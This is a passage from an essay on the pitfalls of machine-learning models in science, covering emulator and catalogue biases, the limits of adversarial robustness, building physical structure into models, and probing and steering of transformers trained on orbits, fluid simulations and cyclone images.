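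If scientists recheck only surprising results, the errors that remain favour what they already believed. Suppose the expected result is true in 90 of 100 experiments and false in the other 10, and emulator errors reverse the apparent result in a fifth of each group. Then 26 experiments appear to give surprising results, of which 18 are false alarms and 8 are real discoveries. Repeating all 26 with the full simulation removes the false alarms. But nobody repeats the other 74, so the two discoveries that emulator errors have hidden among them are missed.

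Hogg and Villar see no simple fix. Repeating every analysis with the full simulation would make the emulator pointless, and no finite set of tests can cover all the possible starting conditions of a cosmological simulation. A partial remedy would be to repeat a random sample of experiments with the full simulation, chosen before anyone sees their results. This would show roughly how common hidden discoveries are, though it wouldn't uncover all of them.

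Full simulations may cause the same bias, since scientists rarely have the computing time to repeat those either. Hogg and Villar respond that emulators greatly widen the gap between the computation needed for an analysis and the computation needed to check it properly. They also cite adversarial attacks as evidence that emulators depart from their simulations, but their warning doesn't depend on that evidence, because any emulator with errors of unknown size will produce the bias if people check only the surprising results.

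The attack they cite, by Horowitz and Melchior, was also on a different kind of model. That model infers cosmological parameters from a map of matter, while an emulator typically predicts data from parameters. The difference matters because an attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs. For a linear model with equal weights, the advantage is a factor in the hundreds for a large photograph but only about 2.4 for an emulator with six input parameters. An emulator that turns a coarse simulation into a detailed one may have millions of inputs, so it is more likely to be vulnerable. The attacks on learned weather models are closer to this case, although those models learned from a record that combines a simulation with observations.

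An attack on an emulator would be unusually easy to judge. Scientists could search for a damaging input using only the emulator, which takes little compute, and then run the full simulation once at that input to see whether the two disagree. That would settle premise 2 without anyone having to decide whether the change looked important. If they can run only a few full simulations for testing, this is also a better way to find large errors than choosing test inputs at random.

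### Small biases in a large catalogue

Hogg and Villar also warn about catalogues. Astronomers often have careful measurements of a few thousand stars and spectra of many more. They train a regression on the measured stars and use it to label the rest. Even when each label is as accurate as the spectrum allows, averages of the labels can be badly wrong.

This happens because the most accurate guess about a single star lies closer to the average of the training data than the star's own measurement does. Suppose that stars have an average age $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a spectrum gives a measurement $m$ of the age with a typical error $s$. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

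$$\mu + k\,(m-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

If the stars' ages average 7 billion years with a standard deviation of 4 billion, and the measurement error is 2 billion, then $k$ is 0.8. Using this estimate instead of the raw measurement reduces the typical error for individual stars from 2 billion years to 1.8 billion. But a group of stars that are all 12 billion years old will get an average estimate of 11 billion. For one star, this bias of 1 billion years is smaller than the random scatter in its estimate, which is 1.6 billion. Averaging 10,000 such stars reduces the random scatter to 0.016 billion years but leaves the bias unchanged, so the error in the average is more than 60 times the random scatter.

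Hogg and Villar demonstrated the problem with artificial data designed to look a little like stellar spectra. Each star's age depended on the size of its orbit in the galaxy. They trained a small network on 4,096 stars, checked it on 2,048 others and used it to label 100,000 more. The check showed no strong bias in individual labels. Yet the relation between age and orbit among the 100,000 labelled stars was off by about 30 error bars, with the largest departures at the two ends of the range. All the stars came from the same source, so unusual inputs didn't cause this error. The original 4,096 labels gave a less precise relation that agreed with the truth, so Hogg and Villar advise investigators in this position to "just use the training set".

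This bias does not depend on adversarial vulnerability. If someone altered the measurement $m$ by 1 billion years, the best estimate would move by only 0.8 billion, so the biased method is more robust than using the raw measurement. Better spectra reduce the bias, but even with a measurement error of 0.5 billion years instead of 2, the average of the 10,000 old stars would still be wrong by about 16 error bars. A better approach is to publish likelihoods, which give the probability of a star's spectrum at each possible age. Users can combine these without counting the influence of the training set thousands of times. Generative models such as The Cannon, one of the three models that Huang and colleagues attacked, can produce these likelihoods.

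### Why robustness is not enough

If a use needs a model that represents its target, resisting every attack anyone has tried isn't enough. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, and a co-folding model that still places a drug in a binding pocket that has been destroyed is robust to a change that should have altered its prediction.

A model can also respond reliably to the wrong thing. If the ripples from camera A had been strong instead of faint, the network that relied on them would have passed any test with small perturbations, because only a conspicuous change would have fooled it. It would still have been detecting the camera and not the star. Robustness depends on the size of the pattern a model relies on, and a large pattern can come from the instrument as easily as from the target.

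Adversarial training can nevertheless improve what a model has learned. Si Jiang, Sirui Lu and Dong-Ling Deng studied networks that classify phases of matter, for example by whether a material is magnetised. A standard problem is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Its magnetisation is the average of these values. On a 30-by-30 grid, reversing one magnet changes the average by about 0.002, so if a classifier had learned the magnetisation, its output would hardly change.

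Jiang, Lu and Deng found that classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy were extremely vulnerable to small computed changes to their inputs. Maps of the networks' internal activity suggested that the networks had not adequately captured the relevant physical principles and symmetries. After adversarial training, the classifiers were more consistent with the physics and resisted certain kinds of attack. But the researchers could recognise the improvement only because they already knew the physics. For a material whose phases nobody understood, resistance to attack would not show whether a classifier had found the right quantity.

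### Building in known physics

Hogg and Villar would rather build physical structure into the model from the start, including symmetries, conservation laws and solvers for differential equations. This structure guarantees that the model responds correctly to certain changes in any input, which testing can't do. For example, moving or rotating a whole molecule doesn't change its energy, and it can't change the prediction of a network that receives only the distances between the atoms.

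The guarantee covers only those changes. A molecule of 100 atoms has 300 coordinates, and moving or rotating it as a whole accounts for six independent directions of change, so an attacker can still change the molecule in the other 294.

Physical units can be more restrictive. One of the methods that Hogg and Villar cite makes a model respect them exactly. If the period of a pendulum depends only on its length $L$, the acceleration due to gravity $g$ and the largest angle $\theta_0$, then the only way to get a time out of $L$ and $g$ is $\sqrt{L/g}$. Any model that respects units must therefore have the form

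$$T = \sqrt{L/g}\;\varphi(\theta_0)$$

and the data have only to determine $\varphi$, a function of one number. Such a model can't be wrong about how the period depends on length, though it can be wrong about wide swings. The guarantee is only as good as the physics behind it. If air resistance matters and the scientist has left it out, no quantity of data will correct the model.

### A network trained on planetary orbits

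Scientists can test whether a network has learned physics that nobody built into it without using an adversarial attack. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data.

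To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, they looked at how it generalised from very little data, since scientists use theories to do this. They made 100 small training sets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of a planet's true state, meaning its mass and its position and velocity relative to the sun. They retrained a copy of the network on each set and compared its predictions for other orbits with those of a model that received the true state directly. Relative to the physical state, the network was excessively invariant, because the copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states. It was also excessively sensitive, because they gave different answers for orbits whose states were very similar.

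They also retrained the network to predict the strength of gravity on each planet, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. Three did not contain the distance, and one was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model given the true state.

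Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The results were nearly the same, and this time the formula was $m_1/e^{r}$. This partly answers the objection that a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the earlier training data contained little information about it.

The training task may explain the failure. Kepler's ellipses predict where planets will be without reference to force, and training rewarded the network only for getting positions right. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained one to output the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

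In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the rounding. Each of the 7,000 values began as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. It learned this only partly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's internal code had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a network that represents positions this imprecisely can't reliably calculate the distance on which gravity depends. On a simpler problem, ten times as much training data reduced the shortfall in $R^2$ by a factor of about 14, but ten times as many symbols raised it by a factor of about 21.

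Giving the network continuous coordinates removes the problem, but small errors then build up as it makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. Adding noise to the positions during training kept this in check. With both changes, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues also had to restrict how far back the network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

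$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can simply continue the curve, while one that sees only the latest positions has to work out the acceleration. They report that shortening the view turned a Keplerian model into a Newtonian one.

So a few general design choices can change what a network represents. This is less helpful to someone studying an unknown system, because she couldn't tell from predictions alone which design led the network to represent the mechanism. A network can also predict a planet's position by continuing an ellipse. The researchers could tell which networks represented the mechanism because they knew Newton's law.

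### Measuring without retraining

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that retraining destroyed the physics that Vafa's group was looking for. In the data for one of the force tests, the star always had the same mass, and they think this led the network to lose information about speed and distance. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a linear readout from one of its layers to the force. The table gives the results on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

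| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Retraining can also hide a failure. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, a linear readout of the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%. Retraining the whole network reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the new task during the test. A test that retrains the network can therefore miss a representation the original network had or suggest one it lacked. This makes Vafa's results weaker evidence than they first appear that the original network contained nothing like a force.

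The evidence that it did contain Newton's law, however, is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 tests, which makes the result look better than it is. The formula they extracted adds a $1/r^2$ term to a leftover term that contains the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law the masses multiply $1/r^2$, so doubling the star's mass doubles the force, but in this formula the star's mass appears only in the leftover term. They acknowledge that the formula is an approximation.

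Another reported success may show only that the network had kept a number it was given. In simulated turbulent gas, the readout gave the internal energy as 1.48 times the pressure, very close to the correct factor of 1.5, but pressure was one of the network's inputs. The comparison with raw inputs doesn't rule this out, because it used a separate weight for each point of the grid, while the readout of the network used the same weights everywhere. With a weight of 1.5 everywhere, the raw pressures would have given the current internal energy exactly.

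A readout also can't show that the network uses a quantity it contains. To test that, researchers have to change the quantity inside the network and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

### Steering a physics model

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) did this with Walrus, a large transformer trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They ran it on fluid flows with vortices and on smooth flows, averaged its internal activity at the last stage before the output for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. During new forecasts, they added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. This is in effect an attack on the network's internal activity, designed to produce a meaningful change instead of a mistake.

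Adding the vortex pattern to a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from a swirling flow made the flow smooth. Other patterns, found the same way, blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids and made events happen earlier or later. The patterns also had related effects in systems they didn't come from. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex pattern added swirls along the shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected. It also turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices.

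The chemical result could mean that Walrus has an abstract concept of rotation that applies across physics, or that the pattern makes any output look swirly. Fear and colleagues raise the second possibility and leave it open. Some of their results look unphysical. Subtracting one version of the vortex pattern inverted the pressure field when it should have flattened it, and forcing vortices into a flow that was far from forming them badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

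They judged the results largely by eye, which is uncomfortably close to the "yikes" standard that Hogg disliked in early work on attacks. Because these flows obey known equations, researchers could apply a stricter test. They could put the steered velocities and pressures into the equations, measure how far the equations are from balancing, and compare that error with the error for Walrus's ordinary forecasts.

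### Storms that look alike

When scientists can't check a model against the full equations, a single known relation between two of its outputs can serve as a test. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, used such a test for tropical cyclones. They collected satellite images of 3,928 storms between 1980 and 2024, ran them through several unmodified general-purpose image networks, and fitted linear readouts of each storm's central pressure and wind speed.

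Storms close to the equator need stronger winds to sustain the same central pressure, because the Earth's rotation has less effect there. Yao and colleagues compared the true difference in wind between low and high latitudes with the difference in the readouts' estimates. The estimates were off by about 20% for moderate storms and about 55% for intense ones (defined as having a central pressure below 980 hectopascals).

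Intense storms look much alike from above, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. But a network trained from scratch on the images had lower errors for these storms, so the images contained information about pressure that the readouts did not recover. The general-purpose networks represented physically different storms almost identically, which is excessive invariance in images that no attacker had altered. A more common test did not reveal this problem, because the networks did well on storms from a weather agency whose data had not been used to fit the readouts.

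Passing such a test would not prove that a network represents cyclones, and Yao and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. If these networks fail it, a meteorologist could still use them for rough estimates of moderate storms, but should not use them to tell a very dangerous storm from an even worse one.
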